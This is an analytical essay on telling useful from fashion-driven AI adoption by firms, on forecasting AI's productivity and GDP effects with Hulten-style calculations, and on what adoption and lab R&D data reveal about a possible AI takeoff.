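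Short outages make a tool look more valuable than it is, because people postpone work and catch up later. Suppose an insurer normally settles 1,000 claims a day. During a two-day outage it settles 900 a day, and on the other three working days of that week it settles 1,060 a day. Output fell by 10% during the outage but by only 0.4% over the week.

A firm can also depend on a tool that brings no net gain. If Castell's rules required an AI summary before an adjuster could sign a claim, an outage would stop all payments, even though customers were paid just as fast before the company had AI. A longer interruption is more informative because it gives the company time to return to its old methods.

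An employer can run a better version of this test by withdrawing the tool from a randomly chosen half of a team for two months. If both halves produce the same amount at the same quality and cost, the company can probably do without the licences. The test could miss a modest gain if the team is too small, or if staff who value the tool quietly use personal accounts.

### Which tests work, and who can run them

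Of these tests, random withdrawal best shows whether a tool is useful now, because it measures the effect on output directly. The next best is whether the company renews its licences after a steep price rise, provided that it reviews what it pays for. Plans to spend more, high abandonment rates and executives' disappointment are much weaker evidence, because each is common both in firms where AI is useful and in firms that adopted it because it was fashionable.

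The ranking of these tests changes when the task is to tell fashion from the early part of a J-curve, before AI has produced gains. Taking AI away from a firm at this stage would do no immediate harm, so the best test of present usefulness would wrongly class the firm as following fashion. Renewals do not separate the two cases either, because managers hoping for later gains keep paying, as do managers following fashion. Spending on complements is the best early sign of a J-curve, but it shows only that a firm is investing, not that the investment will produce gains.

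Suppliers hold some of the most useful data. Only they can track use per licence across thousands of customers, including those that left, and sort it by task. Payment companies such as Ramp can see whether a customer stops paying, but not whether anyone used the product. Suppliers could publish the share of each quarter's new customers' licences that are still active after one and two years. This would not reveal any individual customer's business, though a supplier with poor figures would be reluctant to publish them. Gartner (2026), which surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries, warns that most business leaders read too much into figures on access and adoption.

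### Combining the results

Since no single test is decisive, a forecaster has to combine several. The usual method is to multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio for each result:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the tool is useful ÷ chance of the result if only fashion sustains it

Suppose an analyst initially thinks a firm is equally likely to be a useful adopter or a fashion-driven one, and the firm then produces all three results below. The invented numbers show how many out of 1,000 firms of each kind would produce each result.

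| Result | Useful adoption | Fashion only | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps most of its licences after a price rise | 800 | 400 | 2 |
| Use per employee grows in the second year | 600 | 300 | 2 |
| The firm pays for retraining and new processes | 600 | 200 | 3 |

If the three results are independent of each other within each kind of firm, then

odds that the tool is useful = 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 to 1

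Of the 1,000 useful adopters, 288 would produce all three results (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6), compared with 24 of the 1,000 followers of fashion (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2). A firm that produces all three results therefore has a probability of about 92% of being a useful adopter (288 / 312).

But the results may not be independent. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 followers of fashion have a chief executive who has publicly staked the company's future on AI. These firms renew every licence, push staff to use AI more and pay for retraining, whatever the tool achieves. Of the other 900, 300 keep their licences, 200 increase their use and 100 pay for retraining. The totals are still 400, 300 and 200, so each test on its own is as reliable as before.

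However, the number of firms following fashion that produce all three results rises from 24 to about 107: all 100 with a committed chief executive and about seven of the others. The odds fall to 288 to 107, a probability of 73%. The analyst who multiplied the three ratios was too confident, because in many firms all three results reflected the chief executive's enthusiasm.

The results may also tend to occur together among useful adopters, which would raise the probability again. Only 600 useful adopters pay for retraining, so at most 600 could show all three results, and the probability would then be 85%. To find the right figure, the analyst would have to count how often the results occur together in each kind of firm, which would require some firms whose gains researchers had already measured.

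It is often easier to look for evidence that the chief executive cannot influence. Suppose the firm withdraws the tool from a random half of its staff and their output falls, a result four times as likely if the tool is useful as if it is not. The odds of 288 to 107 become 1,152 to 107, and the probability rises from 73% to about 91%. A further increase in the AI budget would have added much less evidence, because the same chief executive would have approved it anyway.

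## Adoption data in forecasts of economic impact

To forecast what AI will do for a whole economy, a forecaster has to add up its effects on millions of firms, most of which nobody has tested. Many economists use a rule that follows from a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978:

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

The economic gain from using AI for a task is roughly the task's share of all costs multiplied by the percentage AI saves on it. If summarising documents makes up 0.2% of all costs and AI halves that cost, the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same workers and equipment. The rule is most accurate when the savings are small.

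### The same rule, a tenfold difference

Daron Acemoglu used this rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and estimated that AI would raise TFP by less than 1% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it in the same year and got ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* puts their inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
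|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years (all four multiplied) | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of all tasks for which firms are expected to use AI, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. Multiplying the other two gives the average saving on total costs, which is 14% and 23% respectively. So most of the tenfold difference comes from how widely firms are expected to use AI.

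Acemoglu chose these inputs before companies had capable AI agents. The 27% comes from early studies of customer support and writing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025, since updated) reports that in an October 2026 interview, Acemoglu acknowledged that agents had arrived faster than expected but maintained that firms were still slow to use AI in production.

A later estimate reaches 20% over ten years. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 AI models or none, and found that each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by 8%. Merali projects that over the coming decade people with AI will be on average 175% more productive at exposed tasks, and calculates

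19.9% × 175% × 57% ≈ 20%

Merali leaves out Acemoglu's 23%, on the assumption that AI is cheap enough to pay for itself on every exposed task. The calculation also uses a productivity gain where Acemoglu's uses a cost saving. Someone who is 175% more productive needs 36% of the time for the same work, which is a saving of 64%. With 64% in place of 175%, the result falls from 20% to 7.2%. With the 23% restored as well, it falls to 1.7%. Much better models therefore raise Acemoglu's forecast only about two and a half times if firms use them for no more tasks than Acemoglu assumed. (They probably will use them for more, since better and cheaper models make more tasks worth automating.)

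The experiment also showed that people can fail to benefit from a stronger model. On analytical tasks, graders gave the strongest models' own answers up to about 6 points out of 7, but people who used AI averaged about 4.3 whether their model was strong or weak. Some of them apparently made good drafts worse.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, include the spread of AI as an explicit input. In their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, AI performs or assists with 4%, 12% and 30% of tasks by 2030. Total factor productivity is then 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% higher than without AI, and GDP is 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% higher. GDP rises more because AI also makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment. Anthropic, which sells AI, published the study, but Korinek and colleagues stress that the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities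 to them. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the figures for 2026 can't show which one the economy is in.

### Adding usefulness and delay

Acemoglu's 23% counts only tasks where AI pays for itself, so it already describes useful adoption, unlike published adoption rates. Replacing it with the Census Bureau's rate of 25% would give a forecast of 0.7%, and replacing it with McKinsey's 89% would give 2.6%. Both substitutions are mistakes, because the rule uses a share of tasks, while these surveys count firms or respondents that use AI for anything.

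A forecaster who starts from reported adoption needs two more terms, the share of it that is useful and the delay before it pays:

TFP gain after *T* years ≈ exposed tasks × reported adoption × useful share × cost saving × (*T* − delay) / *T*

If firms adopt AI at a steady pace over a decade and each gain arrives three years after a firm starts, only adoption from the first seven years has produced gains by the end, so the last term is 7/10.

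The table shows the gain over ten years when one term changes and the others keep their middle values. With every term at its middle value, the gain is 1.3%.

| Term | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic | Range of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of all tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0.6% to 1.9% |
| Exposed tasks for which firms report using AI | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0.6% to 1.9% |
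| Share of that use that is useful | 15% | 40% | 75% | 0.5% to 2.4% |
| Saving on total costs | 14% | 23% | 33% | 0.8% to 1.8% |
| Delay | 6 years | 3 years | 1 year | 0.7% to 1.7% |

The values for exposed tasks and savings roughly cover the range in published forecasts. The values for the useful share come from the surveys described earlier. In those surveys, about one in six AI users noticed an effect on productivity, about two in five credited AI with some effect on earnings, and three-quarters of enterprises reported a positive return. The values for reported adoption and delay are guesses, though a six-year delay is about as long as some executives expect to wait for full payback.

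Uncertainty about the useful share of adoption affects the forecast most. Doubling any of the first four terms doubles the result, so the most uncertain term matters most, and survey estimates vary most for usefulness. A good study of which adoption is useful would therefore improve the forecast more than another survey of how many firms have adopted AI. The 15% estimate may be too low, though, because the surveys count firms that noticed a benefit, and a firm can benefit without noticing.

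Delay matters more over shorter periods. If firms reached the same level of adoption in five years, a six-year delay would reduce the gain to zero, while a one-year delay would leave a gain of 1.5%. Varying the useful share would change the five-year forecast less, from 0.3% to 1.4%. A finance ministry planning its next few budgets should therefore worry mostly about delay, whereas the useful share should matter most to a pension fund with a longer horizon.

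The gain over ten years ranges from 0.04%, with every term at its pessimistic value, to 10%, with every term at its optimistic value. The rule cannot narrow this range without better data. It also leaves out the losses of firms whose adoption fails. Another omission is AI's effect on research, which *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls the most important one in Acemoglu's paper.

### US productivity up to late 2026

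American productivity growth has been strong. Output per hour grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to the first official estimate, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, however, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over the year to that quarter at 2.1%.

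Economists' estimates of how much AI contributed to the increase in productivity growth from 1.3% to 2.4% vary widely. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas cites two of them. The Penn Wharton Budget Model put AI's contribution to TFP growth in 2025 at 0.01 percentage points. A St. Louis Fed calculation found that generative AI may have raised labour productivity by up to 1.1% to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, or roughly 0.4 points a year, which would explain about a third of the increase. But that calculation relies on workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. The executives' answers in the four-country survey imply about 0.1 points a year, or a tenth of the increase.

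A study of more than 12,000 European firms by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues found a larger effect, estimating that adopting AI raised a firm's labour productivity by 4% on average. Because successful firms adopt more, the researchers matched European firms with comparable American ones and used the American firms' adoption to isolate the effect of AI. However, something else that benefits similar firms on both continents could also produce the 4%. If a third of an economy's output came from such adopters, productivity would be about 1.3% higher, far more than executives report.

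The timing is a strong reason to doubt that AI started the acceleration in productivity growth. Growth has been higher since 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year, and at the start of 2024 fewer than 5% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects earlier causes. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so they could have missed a recent effect of AI agents. AI may also be helping to sustain the faster growth, even if something else started it.

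### Data centres raise GDP whether or not users gain

Building and equipping data centres counts towards GDP as investment. Suppose Velmar, the food manufacturer, pays a domestic supplier £480,000 a year for its mostly unused licences. The payment by itself doesn't change GDP, because it adds £480,000 to the supplier's value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) and takes the same amount off Velmar's. But if the supplier spends £300,000 of this on new servers from a domestic factory with spare capacity, GDP rises by £300,000 that year, even though Velmar makes no more food.

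Buying servers from abroad does not raise GDP, because statisticians subtract imports. This matters in the United States, which imports many of its chips. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while imports of AI-related goods held growth back. Home building fell by 3.3% as investment in data centres displaced it. GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% that quarter, according to the first official estimate.

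*Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that the St. Louis Fed divides AI's contribution to GDP growth into information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data centre construction. All four categories measure what companies spend on building and equipping AI, so they don't show whether, for example, an insurer with AI settles more claims.

The boom can also raise national labour productivity even if the companies using AI become no more productive. A chip factory produces far more per worker than the average firm, so when such factories expand and hire people from elsewhere, average output per worker rises. To find gains among users, economists have to look at firms and industries that buy AI and sell something else. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter, which is some evidence against large gains there.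 But factories do a lot of physical work that today's AI doesn't help with, so finance or law would be a better place to look.

### Three readings of the same figures

Some economists believe that the upturn of a J-curve has begun. Erik Brynjolfsson calls it a "harvest phase" after years of investment, according to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Jason Ma, 2026). Jason Furman, a former White House economist, had doubted that AI was visible in the national figures, but accepted Brynjolfsson's view in March 2026. Furman noted that productivity had grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, faster than in any business cycle since 1973 except the dotcom one. Aldasoro and colleagues' study also supports this view, because firms that spent more on training gained more from AI, as we would expect if complementary investments matter.

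The evidence since then has been slightly unfavourable. Brynjolfsson estimates that productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025. In the year to the third quarter of 2026 it grew by 2.1%, while the share of businesses using AI kept rising. One slower year is weak evidence, but if growth fell back to about 1.3% for two or three years while firms kept retraining staff and redesigning work, it would be hard to maintain that earlier investment in AI had begun to raise productivity in 2025.

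Others expect the gains to take decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a better model affects the economy only after companies have built products with it and organisations have changed how they work. The last step, they argue, can go only as fast as people and institutions change. They are also wary of treating AI as one thing. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Imas's post, they imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for cars, bicycles and spacecraft. A forecaster in that world could learn very little about traffic from a "vehicle adoption rate".

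Acemoglu also expects slow progress. He gives the example of speech recognition in a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). In 1997, the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking could transcribe speech with 95% accuracy, but consumers hardly benefited for the next twenty years because of company takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems. Acemoglu expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years.

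This argument is about how deeply firms use AI and what they change, so adoption rates don't refute it, even though they have risen faster than one might expect from it. Large gains within the next few years at ordinary firms outside the technology industry would count against it, as would evidence that firms were handing whole processes to AI without years of reorganisation.

People who expect fast gains from agents predict roughly that, because they think an agent could do much of the reorganising itself. Castell's current AI summarises claims, which then wait for a senior adjuster. An agent that could check the policy, question the customer, decide the claim and pay it would remove the queue, and Castell would not have to redesign its adjusters' work around a tool. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports a similar argument by Imas and co-authors,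 who think the timing of AI's effects may depend on when it becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can coordinate work within a firm.

The strongest objection is that Castell would still need to decide who is liable when the agent pays a fraudulent claim, and a regulator might insist on a human signature. Merali's experiment provides a weaker objection. AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks with several steps and outside tools. The participants used simple chatbots that could not operate those tools, so the result is little evidence about current agents.

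In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, gains are fast enough that GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030. If agents were common by the end of 2028 but growth was still between 2% and 3%, that scenario would be very unlikely, though smaller gains from agents would still be possible.

Most people who follow the subject seem to expect AI to have moderate economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-run forecasts. Even employees of AI companies do not typically assume that better models will quickly transform the economy.

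### Better questions for adoption surveys

Statistical agencies could help to settle this disagreement by measuring usefulness and delay, the two terms that adoption rates leave out. A few extra questions would go a long way:

- What share of your staff used AI for work last week, and for about how many hours?
- For which tasks do they use it, and for what share of those tasks?
- How much has your firm spent in the past year on retraining and on changing processes because of AI?
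- Has your firm stopped using any AI tool in the past year, and if so, why?

Questions about hours matter because a yes-or-no measure can't show how gains change as firms use AI more. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) notes that most existing studies rely on such measures. Suppose that firms whose staff use AI for one hour a week produce 2% more than they would without it. If each additional hour helps as much as the first, they will produce 10% more at five hours. If the first hour provides all the benefit, they will still produce only 2% more. While nearly all users spend one hour a week on AI, a yes-or-no survey will show a 2% gain in both cases, but the gains forecast for five hours will differ by a factor of five.

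Agencies should also keep the wording of their survey questions fixed. When they have to change a question, they can keep asking a random half of the sample the old version for a few rounds to measure how much of any jump comes from the new wording. The Census Bureau changed its question about AI twice within a year, and economists have had to guess at the effect.

### Linking surveys to tax records

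A survey can establish which firms use AI, but executives are poor judges of what it has done for them. Tax offices already hold better evidence. An agency could link the two in four steps:

1. Give each firm in the survey the number it uses on its tax returns.
2. Take its sales and purchases from its tax returns, and subtract one from the other to get its value added.
3. Take its number of employees, and their hours where available, from payroll records.
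4. Remove the firms' names, and let approved researchers compare value added per worker before and after each firm adopted AI.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have shown that surveys of AI use can be usefully linked to official records. They matched surveys of chatbot use in 11 Danish occupations to records of pay and hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. Applying the same method to firms' sales and purchases would come closer to measuring output. Researchers would also need price data to detect gains that firms passed on to their customers.

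The samples could be large enough to find small effects. Detecting a gain of 0.3% takes about 40,000 firms with AI and 40,000 without, if growth in sales per employee varies as much as assumed earlier. The Census Bureau's sample contains 1.2 million businesses. If only a tenth of them gave usable answers and a quarter of those used AI, researchers would have 30,000 users and 90,000 non-users, which is about as informative as 45,000 of each. (Small firms' sales probably vary more than that, so the true requirement may be higher.)

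Better firms adopt more AI, which biases comparisons between adopters and other firms even in a large sample. But if a government scheme for AI training had more applicants than places and officials filled the places by lottery, researchers could use the linked records to measure what the training achieved.

### Why targets for adoption backfire

Governments sometimes set targets for adoption. The European Union's Digital Decade programme aims for 75% of firms to use AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030. A firm can help to meet such a target without gaining anything, and buying a licence is cheaper than redesigning a department. An official trying to meet the target will also find it easier to persuade ten more firms to buy a chatbot than to help one firm use AI well.

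Subsidies tied to adoption give firms a financial reason to adopt AI, on top of the social pressure. Suppose a government pays £5,000 to any firm that starts to use AI, and that a tool costs £8,000 a year to buy and run. A firm that would gain £12,000 from the tool would have bought it anyway, so the grant doesn't change its decision. A firm that would gain £4,000 would normally decline, but with the grant it comes out £1,000 ahead and buys the tool. The country has spent £8,000 on something worth £4,000. The adoption rate rises while the share of adoption that is useful falls, and a forecaster who sees only the adoption rate becomes more optimistic.

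Governments have a better case for subsidising trials that other firms can learn from. A firm that tries AI pays the whole cost, while its rivals can learn from the result for free, so firms probably run too few careful trials. A government could pay part of the cost on condition that the firm measures its output before and after the trial and publishes the result even if the tool fails. Acemoglu similarly recommends subsidies for demonstration projects, though mainly to encourage AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. In the cascade model described earlier, published trial results were a far better guide than the decisions of firms that copied each other.

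## Adoption data in forecasts of AI takeoff

People sometimes cite rising company adoption as a sign that an AI takeoff is near. Adoption could be relevant to a takeoff in four ways: as evidence of what AI can do, through the use of AI in AI research, through revenue from customers, and through the automation of work across the economy. The difference between useful and fashion-driven adoption matters a great deal for automation, somewhat for revenue, and hardly at all for AI research.

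### Adoption as evidence of what AI can do

Adoption rates are a poor guide to AI's abilities, because firms can lag behind the technology or adopt it too early. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The Census Bureau's measure of AI adoption rose by only about seven percentage points between November 2025 and early October 2026. Velmar, the food manufacturer with the idle licences, made the opposite mistake by buying AI before it had a use for it.

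Adoption data also miss unreleased models, since firms can't adopt them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump in ability and otherwise steady progress. The scores of its unreleased models, however, suggest a lasting acceleration.

Forecasters who want to know what AI can do should therefore look at tests of the models. Adoption data is useful only for work that benchmarks cover badly. If insurers let AI settle claims from start to finish for two years and their costs fell, that would be good evidence that AI can do the whole job. But the evidence would come from the insurers' results, and forecasters would learn more from ten careful case studies than from a survey of thousands of firms.

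### AI research inside the laboratories

AI can speed up its own development even if hardly any companies outside a few AI laboratories use it, because the staff of those laboratories do the development. Researchers can study those laboratories directly.

The most detailed public attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

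The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this difference may be because the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

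Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI adds four-fifths of the old rate, and Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without it. If the pace has risen to only 1.4 times the old rate, AI adds about a third of the old rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

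Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes its judgement more credible, but readers have to rely heavily on that judgement.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings used for the estimate.

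The 26% gives only a rough estimate of the speed-up. If the part that Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, all the work would take 74% of the time, making it 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower if Claude led a lot of work that nobody would otherwise have done.

### Testing the laboratories' own figures

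A laboratory that sells AI and uses it has an interest in reporting large gains, so readers should test its figures the same way they test other firms' claims.

The share of code that AI writes does badly on these tests. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. It adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By the third quarter the increase was more than 45-fold, according to Infobae's October report on a company securities filing. The two figures may count code differently, but METR estimates the change in actual progress at about twofold.

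Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that the gain can be small even when AI writes 90% of code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very low value. The GitHub data that Demirer and colleagues studied show a similar gap between code written and software released.

Staff opinions are not much better. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI. In informal emoji polls in October, the average was about 12 times. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. METR's own trials had also shown that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

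The benchmark index is more informative because it measures how good the laboratory's models are rather than how much its staff use AI. It doesn't isolate AI's contribution, though. A laboratory could do that by withdrawing its newest model from a random half of its research teams, but it would risk falling behind its rivals.

Laboratories can also have reasons to understate their gains. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace of progress is a danger threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that its private estimate was just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed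 an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed from current ones.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose. Forecasters therefore cannot simply discount a laboratory's claims the way they might discount Velmar's annual report.

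### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires more than doubling the speed of researchers, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Progress comes from greater computing power and from better algorithms, and researchers mainly improve the algorithms. Let *s* be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, and *m* the number of times faster that algorithms now have to improve. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then

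2 = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*, which gives *m* = 1 + 1/*s*

Algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of earlier progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If their labour and the computers matter equally, then

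speed-up of algorithms = √(speed-up of researchers)

so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the match is weak evidence because other assumptions give very different answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that researchers working five times as fast would be enough to double progress. It also quotes Anthropic's earlier estimate that the gain needed was about ten times what the company then observed, which would be around 40-fold.

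If better models keep making researchers faster, the acceleration could compound. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, whereas researchers still have to decide which experiments are worth running. A survey of how many companies use AI can't show whether the acceleration will compound or what might limit it.

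### Money from customers

Customers' payments support AI development whether or not the customers benefit. Revenue encourages investors to pay for data centres, laboratories use the data centres to train better models, and better models bring in more revenue. In 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion to more than $20 billion while its computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion In 2025*. The similar growth rates are consistent with this cycle, but OpenAI also needs more computers to serve more customers, so the figures do not show how much of the capacity was used to train better models.

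Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic's rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's passed $40 billion in August. Reports in September put it at $70 billion, but Axios reported in October that this figure was $20 billion too high because it counted sales through partners in full.

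Anthropic counts its sales through partners that way, so comparisons between the two companies can mislead, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) warned. Suppose a bank pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The model's developer can report either $100 or $80 in revenue, but it has $80 to spend either way. Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly.

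Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined capital spend of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. Not all of it is for AI, but the total is several times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The loop therefore depends heavily on other businesses' profits and on what investors expect AI to earn later.

Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that competition from open-source models keeps prices down, so customers' payments are more likely to understate AI's value than overstate it. That is reasonable for customers who use what they buy, but Velmar also pays a competitive price and gets almost nothing for it, so its payments overstate the value it receives.

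### What a wave of cancellations would do

The effect of cancellations would depend mostly on who cancelled. Suppose a laboratory earns $50 billion and, in line with Kharazian's estimate, $40 billion of it comes from the top 1% of its customers. If half of the other customers cancelled, the adoption rate would fall by almost half but revenue would fall by only 10%. If the top 1% instead halved their spending, revenue would fall by 40% and the adoption rate would not change.

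For a takeoff forecast, fashion-driven use among the heaviest users therefore matters far more than unused licences at firms like Velmar. Some of the heaviest users inflated their AI use in 2026, as the league tables at Meta and Amazon showed. Customers can also keep using AI but switch to paying another provider. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) reports that cost-conscious customers were increasingly turning to Chinese AI companies.

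Investors could magnify even a small loss. Suppose they expected the laboratory's revenue to triple from $50 billion to $150 billion. The light users then cancel, which cuts revenue by 10% to $45 billion, and investors now expect it only to double, to $90 billion. That is 40% less than they expected before, and they decide how many data centres to finance based on expected revenue.

This would slow AI research but probably not stop it. In the simple model Cotra uses, halving the computing power available for experiments would slow the improvement of algorithms by about 29%, since √½ ≈ 0.71. Existing data centres would remain, and a laboratory with fewer customers could use some of the idle chips for research if it could afford to run them.

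### Automation of the wider economy

In economists' growth models, output can grow explosively if machines replace people in nearly all work, including making more machines. Normally, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are no extra people to run it. That limit disappears if machines need no people. Suppose every £100 of machines produces £40 of output a year after wear and tear, and the economy reinvests half of it. The stock of machines and output then both grow by 20% a year. If AI research also makes each machine more productive, the growth rate itself rises.

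Only useful adoption can produce this kind of growth. If half the machines ran useless software, £100 of machines would produce £20 on average, and growth would be 10% a year instead of 20%. Tasks that still need people would also limit output. If these tasks made up a tenth of all work, output could rise at most tenfold without more people.

The arguments for slow diffusion apply fully here, because ordinary firms would have to hand over whole processes to AI. They apply much less to a laboratory whose staff already use its newest models. A takeoff in AI research could therefore begin while productivity at most companies was still growing slowly. Anthropic similarly expects that AI capable of improving itself would not immediately change how industrial production works.

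### What forecasters got wrong

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, about a third of what it had scored by September.

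Most revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total had already reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of an unusually fast takeoff, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

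Some forecasters were too cautious, but Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecasts in an earlier survey about 2025 were close on several benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

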